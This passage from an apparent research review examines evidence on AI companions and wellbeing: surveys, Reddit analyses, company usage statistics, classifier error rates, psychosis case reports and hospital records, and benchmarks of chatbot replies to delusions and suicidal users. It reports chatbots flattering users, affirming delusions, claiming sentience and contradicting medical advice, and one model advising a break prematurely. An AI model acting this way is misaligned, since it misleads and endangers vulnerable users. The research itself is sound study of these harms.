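Among people who were lonely at the start, 76% of chatbot users are lonely later, compared with 50% of non-users. The gap is just as wide among people who were not lonely at the start. The second equation would give *f* = 0.26, as if using a chatbot raised the risk of loneliness by 26 percentage points.

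The gap arises because 320 of the 340 lonely chatbot users are isolated, compared with 80 of the 160 lonely non-users. Adjusting for loneliness in the first survey does not remove this difference. The first equation would also falsely show loneliness increasing chatbot use by the same amount.

An improved model fixes this by estimating each person's average loneliness and chatbot use and applying the two equations only to departures from those averages. This tests whether someone who uses a chatbot more than usual is lonelier than usual in the next survey. In the invented example they are not, because an isolated person has an 80% chance of being lonely whether or not they used a chatbot beforehand.

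This separation generally takes at least three surveys, and Folk and Dunn had four. They describe their findings as increases, which suggests that they compared each person with themselves over time. If so, a permanent difference between people, such as shyness, could not explain the results.

Changes in people's lives, such as a flatmate moving out, could still affect the results. Folk and Dunn took account of several major events, including moving, breaking up and becoming a parent. A slow illness or a gradual falling-out would be harder to capture.

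### Character.AI users a year later

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a second study of Character.AI users, surveyed 1,182 people, 439 of whom responded again about a year later. Its recruitment rules match those of the one-time survey and the dates overlap, so many of the same people probably took part in both. The two studies should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

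Use often became more personal over the year. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to later use them for companionship and confide in them, whatever their original purpose. Among the 331 people still using chatbots at follow-up, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Another 108 had stopped, which suggests that many people can give up even a regular habit, though the most intensive users were the least likely to stop.

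After accounting for earlier wellbeing and later use, the researchers found no significant direct link between use at the start and wellbeing a year later. They did find indirect links, each calculated by multiplying two associations. For example, one standard deviation more intensity at the start predicted 0.42 standard deviations more at follow-up, and each standard deviation more at follow-up was associated with 0.08 lower wellbeing. The indirect link was therefore about −0.03 (0.42 × −0.08).

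| Kind of engagement | Direct link from use at the start | Indirect link through continued use | Link from later use through in-person contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.03, not significant | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Companionship, from users' descriptions | −0.03, not significant | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.04, not significant | −0.02 | −0.02 |

These figures are in standard deviations and are very small. On the seven-point wellbeing scale, 0.03 standard deviations is at most about a twentieth of a point. When the researchers used people's stated purposes instead of their descriptions, the indirect link for companionship shrank to −0.01 and was not significant. Wellbeing at the start predicted later wellbeing far more strongly, at about 0.75.

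### Measuring the cause and the outcome together

The last column of the table is the study's evidence for social displacement. At follow-up, heavier chatbot users spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. But the same survey measured all three, so the study cannot show which changed first.

Someone who became depressed a month before the follow-up might go out less, talk to a chatbot more and rate their life poorly, even if the chatbot had not displaced any time with other people. The first survey had no question about in-person time, so the study cannot show that anyone's time with other people fell. The analysis also did not adjust for earlier wellbeing when relating chatbot use to in-person time.

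Zhang and colleagues tested how much the timing mattered by simulating chatbot use at points between the two surveys. Chatbot use remained linked to lower wellbeing throughout, but the link weakened as they gave more weight to use at the start. An effect of recent use could produce this pattern, but so could people turning to chatbots because their mood was low at follow-up.

Stronger evidence of displacement comes from the trial in which regular ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for two weeks and saw other people more often. Random assignment avoids the timing problem, but most participants used AI for practical tasks, so it is uncertain whether talking to a Character.AI persona displaces friends in the same way.

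### Who came back after a year

Only 37% of the original Character.AI sample returned. About 60% of the people who took the first survey were no longer active on Prolific, the website that had recruited them, so the researchers could not reach them. Many may have left for reasons unrelated to chatbots, but someone in a crisis might also stop answering surveys.

People who returned for the second survey had initially used chatbots less intensively and reported lower wellbeing than those who did not return. The follow-up sample therefore underrepresents the most intensive users. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but part of that drop arises because less satisfied people were more likely to return.

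The researchers corrected for dropout by estimating each person's chance of returning and including it in their models. They based the estimate on answers to the first survey and the number of Prolific tasks each person had completed successfully. People who had completed many tasks were much more likely to return, and that number probably has little to do with how a chatbot affects someone. The correction can still fail if people left for reasons the first survey did not measure, such as a breakdown several months later.

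### Reddit posts before and after taking up a companion

Surveys depend on what people are willing to report and able to remember. For *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a team led from Aalto University in Finland, used public Reddit posts instead. They identified users who had written phrases such as "my Replika" and collected each user's posts from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. The analysis covered nearly 2,000 active users, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*.

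The researchers compared them with people who posted in forums about ChatGPT and similar chatbots, in forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, or in general forums about films and cute animals. They matched people on how often they posted, the words they used and how much distress their earlier posts expressed. They then used software to look for language typical of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

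To account for wider trends, the researchers subtracted the change in the comparison group from the change among Replika users. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the share of posts that sounded lonely rose from 4% to 6% among Replika users and from 4% to 5% in the comparison group. The researchers would attribute one percentage point of the two-point rise to Replika.

Replika users' posts came to show more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of the comparison groups. The users' posts also expressed more grief and focused more on relationships, which the researchers consider the more favourable part of a mixed result.

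The method assumes that, without Replika, the two groups would have changed in the same way. The team's interviews with 18 users of AI companions cast doubt on this. Participants often said they had turned to a companion when they were lonely or grieving, or when a relationship was breaking down. Matching people on a year of earlier posts would not capture a divorce that began the week before someone installed Replika, and that person's posts might have become sadder even without the app.

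The date of a first forum post is also a poor guide to when someone began using Replika, because some people probably used it for months before they posted. The researchers searched for users in posts from January 2023 onwards. In February, Replika removed erotic role play, and many users protested. Anyone who joined a forum to complain would appear to have just started using a companion, and any grief they expressed might be about the update.

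The interviews help explain how companions might both help and harm. Some participants practised difficult conversations with a chatbot before having them with a person, such as a supervisor at work. Others came to rely too much on the chatbot or withdrew from people. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, told Aalto University that companions make human relationships seem more demanding, and that over time "people stop reaching out". The Reddit analysis did not measure whether people contacted their friends less, so the claim that they stop reaching out rests mainly on the interviews.

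### Do isolated users fare worse?

*How AI companions could deepen social inequality*, a September 2026 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, argues that the benefits of AI companions go to people who are already well connected, while the risks fall on isolated people. If so, companions could widen the wellbeing gap between the two groups even if their average effect is close to zero.

Some evidence suggests that the benefits depend on having other people around. In an experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, people who used AI to rehearse a difficult conversation were more likely to go on to have it than people who used AI for something unrelated. Such rehearsal is little use to someone who has lost touch with everyone.

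Isolated people also seem more likely to turn to chatbots for company, as both the one-time Character.AI survey and Folk and Dunn's study found. Herbener and Damholdt (2025) examined chatbot use and social connectedness among Danish high-school students, asking whether lonely students were turning to chatbots for companionship. Zhang and colleagues cite it among studies linking companion use to loneliness, problematic reliance or less social contact. Reverse causation could explain such an association.

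The evidence that companions harm isolated people more than others is weaker. In the one-time survey, the wellbeing gap between companionship users and other users was about the same however many close relationships people had. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was correlated with higher wellbeing, most strongly among very lonely people. The inequality argument predicts the opposite, but this finding is also only a correlation. Lonely people who are well enough to try something new may already be happier than other lonely people.

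Companions could widen the wellbeing gap between isolated people and others even if they harmed every user equally, because isolated people use them more for company. The Character.AI survey suggests this effect would be small. People one standard deviation below average in close relationships were 3 percentage points more likely to use chatbots mainly for company. Even if chatbots caused the whole 0.48-point difference in wellbeing associated with this use, that would lower the group's average by only 0.014 points. The direct association between close relationships and wellbeing was about 0.5 points, roughly 35 times as large.

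That calculation compares Character.AI users only with one another. Isolated people may also be more likely to start using companions, which a survey of existing users cannot detect. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that it is still unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people. To find out, researchers would need to follow isolated people from before they start using a companion, compare them with similar people who never do, and survey both groups often enough to notice a bereavement or a lost friendship when it happens.

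## Conversation records and company figures

AI companies have records of what people and chatbots wrote to each other, which survey researchers lack. The companies' published figures suggest that people seldom use general-purpose assistants to talk about feelings and relationships, and that a small group of users accounts for much of this use. Even so, OpenAI's estimates imply that over a million people a week show signs of strong attachment to ChatGPT. The records cannot show whether the conversations helped or harmed anyone.

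### How software labels private conversations

Companies use classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to study conversations. They usually give a language model a conversation and a question about it. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used 25 such questions. Five were broad, such as whether a conversation suggested loneliness or dependence on the chatbot. A yes to one of these led to narrower questions, such as whether the chatbot had called the user "honey". The researchers, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, ran about 36 million of these checks on over 3 million conversations. They kept only the answers, and nobody read the conversations.

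Privacy is the main reason for working this way, though people at OpenAI do read some chats. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that reviews disturbing messages and cannot keep up.

Researchers who never see the text usually check the classifier's labels by testing it on conversations that people are allowed to read, such as WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Deming, a Harvard economist who has worked on OpenAI's data, reports that human raters agreed with the model more often than with one another. This is reassuring about the classifier, but the raters' frequent disagreement also shows that many messages are ambiguous.

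### What people use ChatGPT for

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, applied this method to about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. They assigned each sampled message to one of 24 topics. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play for 0.4%. An earlier *Harvard Business Review* article ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI, but it drew on forums such as Reddit, where people tend to write about uses they find remarkable.

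Even 1.9% of ChatGPT's messages is about 47 million a day, based on the total of 2.5 billion in United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. The 1.9% share is also compatible with Pew's finding that 10% of US adults use chatbots for emotional support, since Pew counted people and not messages.

The 1.9% figure excludes some personal conversation. Each message could have only one topic, and questions about health and self-care counted as practical guidance. A request for help wording a difficult letter to a sister would probably count as writing. If someone talks to ChatGPT about football every night because no one else is home, those messages might not be counted under relationships.

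The figure also doesn't measure how often people ask AI for everyday help instead of asking another person. Those requests, such as for recipes or advice on how to fix things, are in the other 98%. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total during the period Chatterji and colleagues studied, so if asking ChatGPT does replace asking a relative, there are now more opportunities for that to happen.

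OpenAI has since continued the series. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reported that the work-related share of messages on consumer accounts fell steadily until December 2025. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the data to September 2026 and breaks topics down by users' age. Its "self-expression" category combines talk about relationships with games and role-play, so it is a poor measure of companionship. "Personal" use is broader still and includes tasks such as planning a holiday.

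### Emotional conversations with Claude

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025. The company excluded requests to produce text, such as stories and blog posts, and had Claude identify conversations in which people wanted interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, company, or romantic or sexual role-play. These made up 2.9% of all conversations, with companionship and role-play together accounting for less than 0.5%.

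The figure is low partly because Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic role-play, prohibits sexual content and admits only adults. The company warns that platforms built for companionship may look very different. Anthropic's figure is also a share of conversations, while Chatterji and colleagues counted messages, so the two results agree only in a general way.

Anthropic also found that people's language became slightly more positive between the first three and last three messages of a conversation, and called the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring. The reassurance is weak because people often begin by describing a problem and then discuss it more calmly, as Anthropic acknowledges. Anthropic also told its classifier to judge tone and ignore the subject. The instructions, published in *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025), give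 "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of positive sentiment, so a suicidal user who grew calm would have counted as an improvement. The study did not examine delusions or extreme use, or follow anyone across conversations.

A year later, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 639,000 conversations, each from a different user. In roughly 6% of them, the user asked what to do in their own life. This definition included questions about careers, health and money, so the figure does not mean that emotional use had doubled. Relationships were the subject of 12% of the guidance conversations, or about 0.7% of the whole sample.

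Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. Users argued back more often in conversations about relationships, and Claude was more likely to be sycophantic when they did. It sometimes agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side.

Conversation records can reveal flattery that surveys miss, because people who are flattered into thinking themselves blameless may never notice it. But another version of Claude graded the conversations and may have some of the same blind spots. Anthropic checked only a small subset by hand.

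### A small group within the heavy users

Phang and colleagues focused on ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, where they expected emotional use to be most common. Each day they listed the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages, and they counted anyone who ever made the list as a "power user". These power users showed more signs of emotional use than a random sample of the feature's users on every classifier, and more than twice as many on some.

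The power users also differed greatly from one another. Among the roughly 6,000 who spoke mostly English, most triggered a typical classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth triggered it regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. The researchers ranked users separately for each classifier, so the users ChatGPT most often called by pet names were not necessarily those who most often sounded lonely.

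An average of 2% emotional messages could mean that everyone occasionally talks about feelings, or that one person in fifty talks about nothing else. The results from Phang and colleagues fit the second case better, at least among people who use voice heavily. They can't be used to estimate the proportion for ChatGPT users as a whole, because the study chose its power users for being unusual.

The researchers also followed the power users for up to three months. Among those active on at least 14 days, emotional signs mostly stayed level or declined, but rose in a small minority. This is evidence that heavy use does not steadily deepen most people's bond with the chatbot, although the bond may have formed before the study began. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or something in the person's life caused the rise.

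A survey gave some evidence that the classifiers detect something real. Among about 400 respondents who spoke mostly English, those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend showed more affection towards it in their conversations and sought more support from it. The respondents chose to answer a pop-up questionnaire, so they may not be typical even of power users.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

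The most widely quoted company figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), which estimates what share of users show certain signs in a given week. The last column of the table multiplies each rate by 1.2 billion weekly users, the number OpenAI gave in September 2026.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, at 1.2 billion users |
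|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.8 million |

One person can show several signs, so the rows overlap and should not be added. The suicide figure for messages is based on a looser definition than the one for users, because it includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

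The 0.15% figure for attachment comes from this OpenAI post, though some later accounts credit it to other studies. It covers a category that OpenAI defined itself, which differs from emotional dependence and includes signs that someone is attached to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

The estimate for attachment is 1.2 billion users × 0.15% = 1.8 million people. It combines a rate from October 2025 with a user count from eleven months later. Platformer did the same calculation with 800 million users when the rates came out, and got 1.2 million. The extra 600,000 people come entirely from user growth, assuming the rate has not changed. It may well have changed, because OpenAI altered ChatGPT's behaviour in the update it announced alongside the rates, and later withdrew GPT-4o, the model to which some users were most attached. If the rate has halved, the estimate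 is 900,000.

These are also weekly figures. If the same people show signs of attachment every week, the yearly total is no larger than the weekly number. It could be many times larger if different people do so each week, though most of them would have had only a passing episode.

OpenAI's later posts do not update its estimates of how many users are in distress. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives a figure of 900 million weekly users and describes new safeguards, and *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports better results on internal safety tests.

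### Why most flagged users can be false alarms

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change its estimates, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. To illustrate, suppose that 0.15% of users have some condition, and that a classifier flags 90% of the people who have it (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99.8% of those who do not (its specificity).

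| Among 1 million users | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Do not have it | 1,997 | 996,503 | 998,500 |
| Total | 3,347 | 996,653 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 3,347 flagged users, or 40%, have the condition. The classifier is wrong about the other 60%, even though it makes a mistake about only one healthy user in 500. In general, if *p* is the share of people with the condition, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the share of flags that are correct is:

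*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

When *p* is tiny, the healthy group is so large that even a very low error rate in it produces more flags than the sick group can.

A simple count of flags would also put the condition at 0.33% of users, more than double the true rate. Researchers who know the error rates can correct for this. If *f* is the share of users flagged, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the true share is (*f* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1), which gives 0.15% in this example. But a small mistake about the error rates can make the corrected figure badly wrong. If the specificity were really 99.7% and the researchers believed it was 99.8%, they would estimate 0.26%.

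OpenAI's system cannot have exactly these error rates if 0.15% is an uncorrected count of flagged users, because false alarms alone would make up about 0.2% of users. Either its specificity is higher or OpenAI corrected the count. The post gives neither the sensitivity nor the specificity, so outsiders cannot tell whether the true rate is above or below 0.15%, or by how much.

Measuring an error rate this small requires many hand-checked conversations. Anthropic compared Claude's labels with those of human raters on 100 conversations, and the two agreed on the type of emotional conversation 84% of the time. A sample of that size is enough to identify a very inaccurate classifier, but not to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 0.2% from one of 1%. Even zero false alarms in 100 healthy conversations would be consistent with a rate of up to about 3%.

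False alarms also accumulate with use. Suppose a company counts a user as distressed as soon as one message is flagged, and the classifier wrongly flags one message in 10,000. Someone who sends 500 messages in a week then has about a 5% chance of being wrongly counted, compared with 0.1% for someone who sends ten. Heavy users would look more distressed even if they were not. Phang and colleagues ran a separate analysis to adjust for a similar bias in long conversations.

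A false alarm does little harm if it only shows a helpline number to someone who did not need it. OpenAI said in February 2026 that it would let adults name a trusted contact to be notified if they might need support, and a false alarm sent to that contact, such as the user's mother, would be more serious.

### What conversation records cannot show

Even a perfect classifier could label only what is in the conversation. Two people might write to ChatGPT about loneliness in much the same words, though one sees friends the next day and the other speaks to nobody all week. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, 22% of people mentioned that they had also turned to family, friends, professionals or other sources. The rest may have done so without mentioning it.

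The records also do not show what would have happened without the chatbot. A woman who asks Claude whether to leave her husband might otherwise have asked her sister or no one. The transcript could be the same whether Claude displaced a conversation with her sister or provided the only one she had. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot measure whom people would have asked instead. The trial in which people gave up AI assistants for two weeks could address this because it had a comparison group.

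It is just as hard to establish whether a user was already unwell. In any population of a billion, some people will develop psychosis or plan suicide in a given week, and some of them will write to a chatbot about it. OpenAI's 0.07% therefore does not mean that ChatGPT made 0.07% of its users ill. To find out whether ChatGPT contributed, researchers would need the rate among similar people who do not use it. A transcript helps somewhat, since a delusion in the first message cannot have come from that conversation. But one that first appears in the fortieth message might have been developing for months, or have come from an earlier chat on another service.

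When a user stops writing, the company cannot tell from that alone whether the person has recovered, switched to Gemini or been hospitalized.

### Who controls the data

Companies decide which questions to study with these records and which results to publish. For example, OpenAI (2026) introduced OpenAI Signals, the programme behind its regular ChatGPT figures, to inform decisions about the workforce and economic policy. The programme covers adoption, regional differences, and use at work and outside work, but not rates of distress. Researchers who study AI and jobs can therefore follow these figures over time, but OpenAI's mental-health estimates cover one month in 2025.

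The programme also leaves out users who give their age as under 18 and suppresses figures for small groups. It adds random noise to its statistics so that nobody can identify an individual. These protections are sensible, but they make the data least informative about teenagers and about rare, severe harm.

There is no sign that the companies have falsified anything, and some of their published findings are unflattering. Phang and colleagues, for example, reported that very heavy use was correlated with signs of dependence. But outsiders cannot know what the companies have chosen not to publish or study. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI had never examined users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before that collaboration. OpenAI also has money at stake. Axios noted that more personal use could help its advertising business,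 and evidence that such use harms people could be used against the company in court.

Regulators can demand information that companies do not volunteer. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, to supply information about chatbots that act as companions, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*. Researchers outside the agency will benefit only if the answers become public.

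Researchers can also get conversation records without going through the companies, because users can download their chats and donate them, as 237 people did in the Character.AI survey. Researchers can then compare what the chatbot said with what the person reports about the rest of their life. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis of transcripts from users with delusions, in which chatbots frequently reinforced the false beliefs. A survey could not have established this, because people experiencing a delusion are poor judges of whether a chatbot encouraged it. Researchers cannot tell from the transcripts how common such conversations are, since people whose chats went badly have more reason to donate them.

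Company records can supply the denominator that donated chats lack, and combining the two would strengthen both. A company could invite a random sample of users to share their records and answer questionnaires over a year, with independent researchers choosing the questions. For users who do not want strangers reading their chats, outside researchers could write a classifier for the company to run, and the company could return only the counts. Phang and colleagues have published the questions they used to classify chats, so other researchers can try them on donated chats and measure how often the classifications are wrong.

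## Case reports and lawsuits over delusions and suicide

Doctors have described patients whose delusions grew during long conversations with chatbots, and families have sued over suicides that followed such conversations. Chat logs leave little doubt that chatbots have affirmed delusions. It is much less clear how often this makes someone ill, or whether they would have fallen ill anyway.

### What a case report can show

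A case report is a clinician's detailed account of one patient, and a case series describes several patients with a similar problem. Doctors use them to detect harms that are too rare or develop too slowly for trials to find. In 1961, for example, reports of babies with severe limb defects exposed the danger of thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea.

Those reports were convincing because such defects were otherwise very rare. Psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that often involves delusions, is more common. If 25 in every 100,000 adults have a first episode each year, which is close to the usual estimates, then 25,000 of 100 million chatbot users would have one each year even if chatbots harmed nobody. Some of them would have discussed their delusions with a chatbot, and a doctor could write a striking report about any of those cases.

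Case reports cannot show how common such cases are, because doctors publish the ones they find unusual and nobody counts the users who stayed well. They also cannot establish that a chatbot caused the harm, since nobody can observe the same patient without the chatbot. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) had excerpts from their patient's conversations that showed the chatbot supporting his delusions and contradicting medical advice. But they diagnosed a substance-induced manic episode, so the chatbot was only one possible influence.

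The chatbot's role is just as hard to determine in other cases. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. Her parents found thousands of messages going back three months. But when they took her to hospital, she had a mild fever after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia and confusion, so doctors also had to look for a physical illness. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages when doctors diagnosed psychosis. He started spending most evenings with an AI chatbot after the diagnosis, so the chatbot may have prolonged his illness but probably did not start it.

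### From an editorial to hospital records

The press and researchers use "AI psychosis" to describe delusions that begin or worsen during heavy chatbot use, but it is not a diagnosis. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, raised the possibility in a 2023 editorial. According to PsyPost, he argued that talking to something that seems alive, while knowing it is a machine, could set off psychosis in people prone to it, especially if the chatbot confirmed far-fetched ideas. No case had been verified yet, so he had to imagine examples, such as a user who thinks a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot.

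Users and their relatives then began writing to Østergaard, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots and risk of delusions*. He called for case reports from clinics as one of the first steps in research. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found only seven articles on AI psychosis, six of which were conceptual.

Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, identify three common themes in the reported cases. Some people believe they are having a spiritual awakening or uncovering hidden truths, some believe the AI is conscious or godlike, and some believe it returns their love. Grandiose delusions are more common than paranoid ones, and most cases start with everyday use. Hallucinations and disorganised speech, which are typical of many psychotic illnesses, are rare in these reports, so some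 researchers prefer the term "AI-associated delusions".

Two teams have since searched health records for cases. Østergaard led the Danish search, which Aarhus University describes in *New research*. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) describe the American search, at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*.

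| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Patients in psychiatric or behavioural care | 53,974 | 215,712 |
| What the researchers counted | Any possible harm to mental health | Chatbot use that worsened psychosis |
| Patients affected | 38 (0.07%) | 28 (0.013%) |
| Patients with delusions or psychosis | 11 (0.02%) | 28 (0.013%) |

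The Danish cases also included six patients with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and five with eating disorders. The notes described 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as understanding their symptoms or relieving loneliness, compared with 38 who may have come to harm.

Both percentages are probably too low, because the clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots and the researchers could find only what someone had written down. Østergaard calls the Danish cases "the tip of the iceberg", though he thinks greater awareness among staff explains part of the increase in cases over time. Bergson and colleagues compare their 0.013% with OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.07% for possible psychosis or mania, but OpenAI's figure comes from software that flags conversations, not from diagnoses.

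The 28 Vanderbilt patients had a median age of 27.5, and 19 were male. Eight had a diagnosis of unspecified psychosis, seven of schizophrenia and seven of bipolar disorder with psychotic features. For 17 of the 28 (61%), this was a first psychotic episode, but most of the group had had mental-health problems before. Twenty-five had taken psychiatric medication in the past, and 16 had previously stayed in a psychiatric hospital.

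Bergson and colleagues also judged the chatbot's role. They concluded that it had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had become the subject of the delusion in six. It seemed to have brought on symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases. They based these judgements on doctors' notes, without the chats, and used categories that nobody has clinically validated.

### How a delusion could grow in conversation

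Most accounts of AI psychosis start with sycophancy. If a person who has slept badly for a week tells a chatbot that the number plates on his street contain a message, a sycophantic chatbot may call this a perceptive observation, whereas a friend would probably question it. Au Yeung and colleagues trace this tendency to training in which people rate a model's replies and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the highly rated ones. Raters tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs, whether or not they are true.

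The user then returns with a more elaborate version of the belief. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) propose in *Characterizing the spiral* that the chatbot strengthens the belief by copying the user's language, producing material tailored to him and validating his ideas without testing them against reality. If the chatbot remembers earlier sessions, he doesn't have to explain the idea again to a listener who might find it odd. He may also see less of the people who doubt him, which leaves the chatbot as his main source of feedback.

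A chatbot's repeated agreement can mislead someone who treats each instance as independent evidence. Suppose he gives his theory a 1% chance of being true and thinks a chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true theory as with a false one. Each agreement then doubles his odds, so after ten they have risen from 1:99 to about 10:1, and he is 91% sure. But if the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the theory was true, its agreement is not evidence, and he should still give the theory a 1% chance.

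Warning users that chatbots can be sycophantic may not protect them from delusions. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a user who updates his beliefs perfectly rationally. In the model, sycophancy could lead him into a false belief even when he knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and even when it never invented facts. A chatbot can mislead with true statements if it mentions only those that favour the user's theory. The model shows that this is possible, but it cannot show how often it happens to real people.

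Chat logs provide some evidence for the early steps. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages, and the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. Such talk may have kept people chatting, or the chatbot's safeguards may have weakened as conversations got longer.

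The evidence is weakest for the last step, the loss of contact with doubters. Au Yeung and colleagues list withdrawal from people among the patterns in reported cases, but acknowledge that some of them reflect their own clinical interpretation. Psychosis often makes people withdraw even without a chatbot.

### How newer models respond to delusions

Researchers can test the chatbot's part in this process without putting a patient at risk. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 conversation excerpts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. They had a range of models write the next reply to each excerpt, then used another model to judge whether the reply encouraged the delusion.

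In the original conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, 86% of replies showed delusional behaviour such as endorsing the user's belief. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same material, the figure fell to 50%, largely because they had picked these passages for their harmful replies. It is therefore fairer to compare GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model that scored 16%, with the 50% for GPT-4o. Newer or larger models were not consistently better across companies, however, and a version of Grok 4.20 scored 70%.

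When users expressed suicidal thoughts, models also failed to discourage self-harm more often in longer conversations. The failure rate rose from 30% to 41% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. A single-message safety test would miss this. The judging model's ratings matched human ratings only moderately well, so differences of a few points between models may not be real.

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of delusions from that of distress by simulating pairs of conversations in which the same invented person was equally distressed but held a delusion in only one version. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns. Four models with openly available weights did so in 41% to 61%. Some of those four recognised the user's distress about as often in both versions but were far less likely to suggest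 help in the version with the delusion. Telling a model to assess the user's distress before replying did not stop it from confirming delusions.

A chatbot that recognises a delusion may still not reply usefully. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from an invented user who gradually became psychotic. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, never treated the messages as signs of illness. GPT-5.1 Instant began to do so on day 7 but never advised the user to take a break from it. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave that advice on day 3, when the user had reported only mild oddities. The researchers call this premature because a stressed person sent away too early may lose a source of support. They ran only one conversation with each model, so another run might have gone differently.

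### How models respond to suicidal statements

Leading models do well in simulated crises when the test allows for a long conversation. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models in 125 configurations on 200 simulated conversations, most of which involved suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. The average score was 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement and 79.9 for exploring risk, which means asking the questions a clinician would need answered. The lowest score for exploring risk was 22.1, so a weak model can sound caring without finding out how much danger someone is in.

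Models do worse when the person only hints at suicide. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) describes an earlier test in which DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96% of explicit statements but only 52% of implicit ones. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which used simulated teenagers, chatbots failed 43% of the applicable safety criteria. Giving the chatbots instructions on how to deal with teenagers reduced this to 25%, but they still missed indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time. Clinicians also find the task difficult. In the K-Bench study, pairs of clinicians who read the same conversation agreed on the severity of suicide risk only 66% of the time.

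These experiments measure only what a chatbot writes, so they can show that a company has reduced a dangerous behaviour but not how many people that behaviour had harmed.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February at 14, after becoming romantically and sexually attached to one of its chatbots. Garcia alleged that the company had released a dangerously designed product to children without adequate warnings or safeguards. She also sued its founders and Google, which had hired them and licensed their technology. Character Technologies argued that its chatbots' output was speech protected by the US Constitution.

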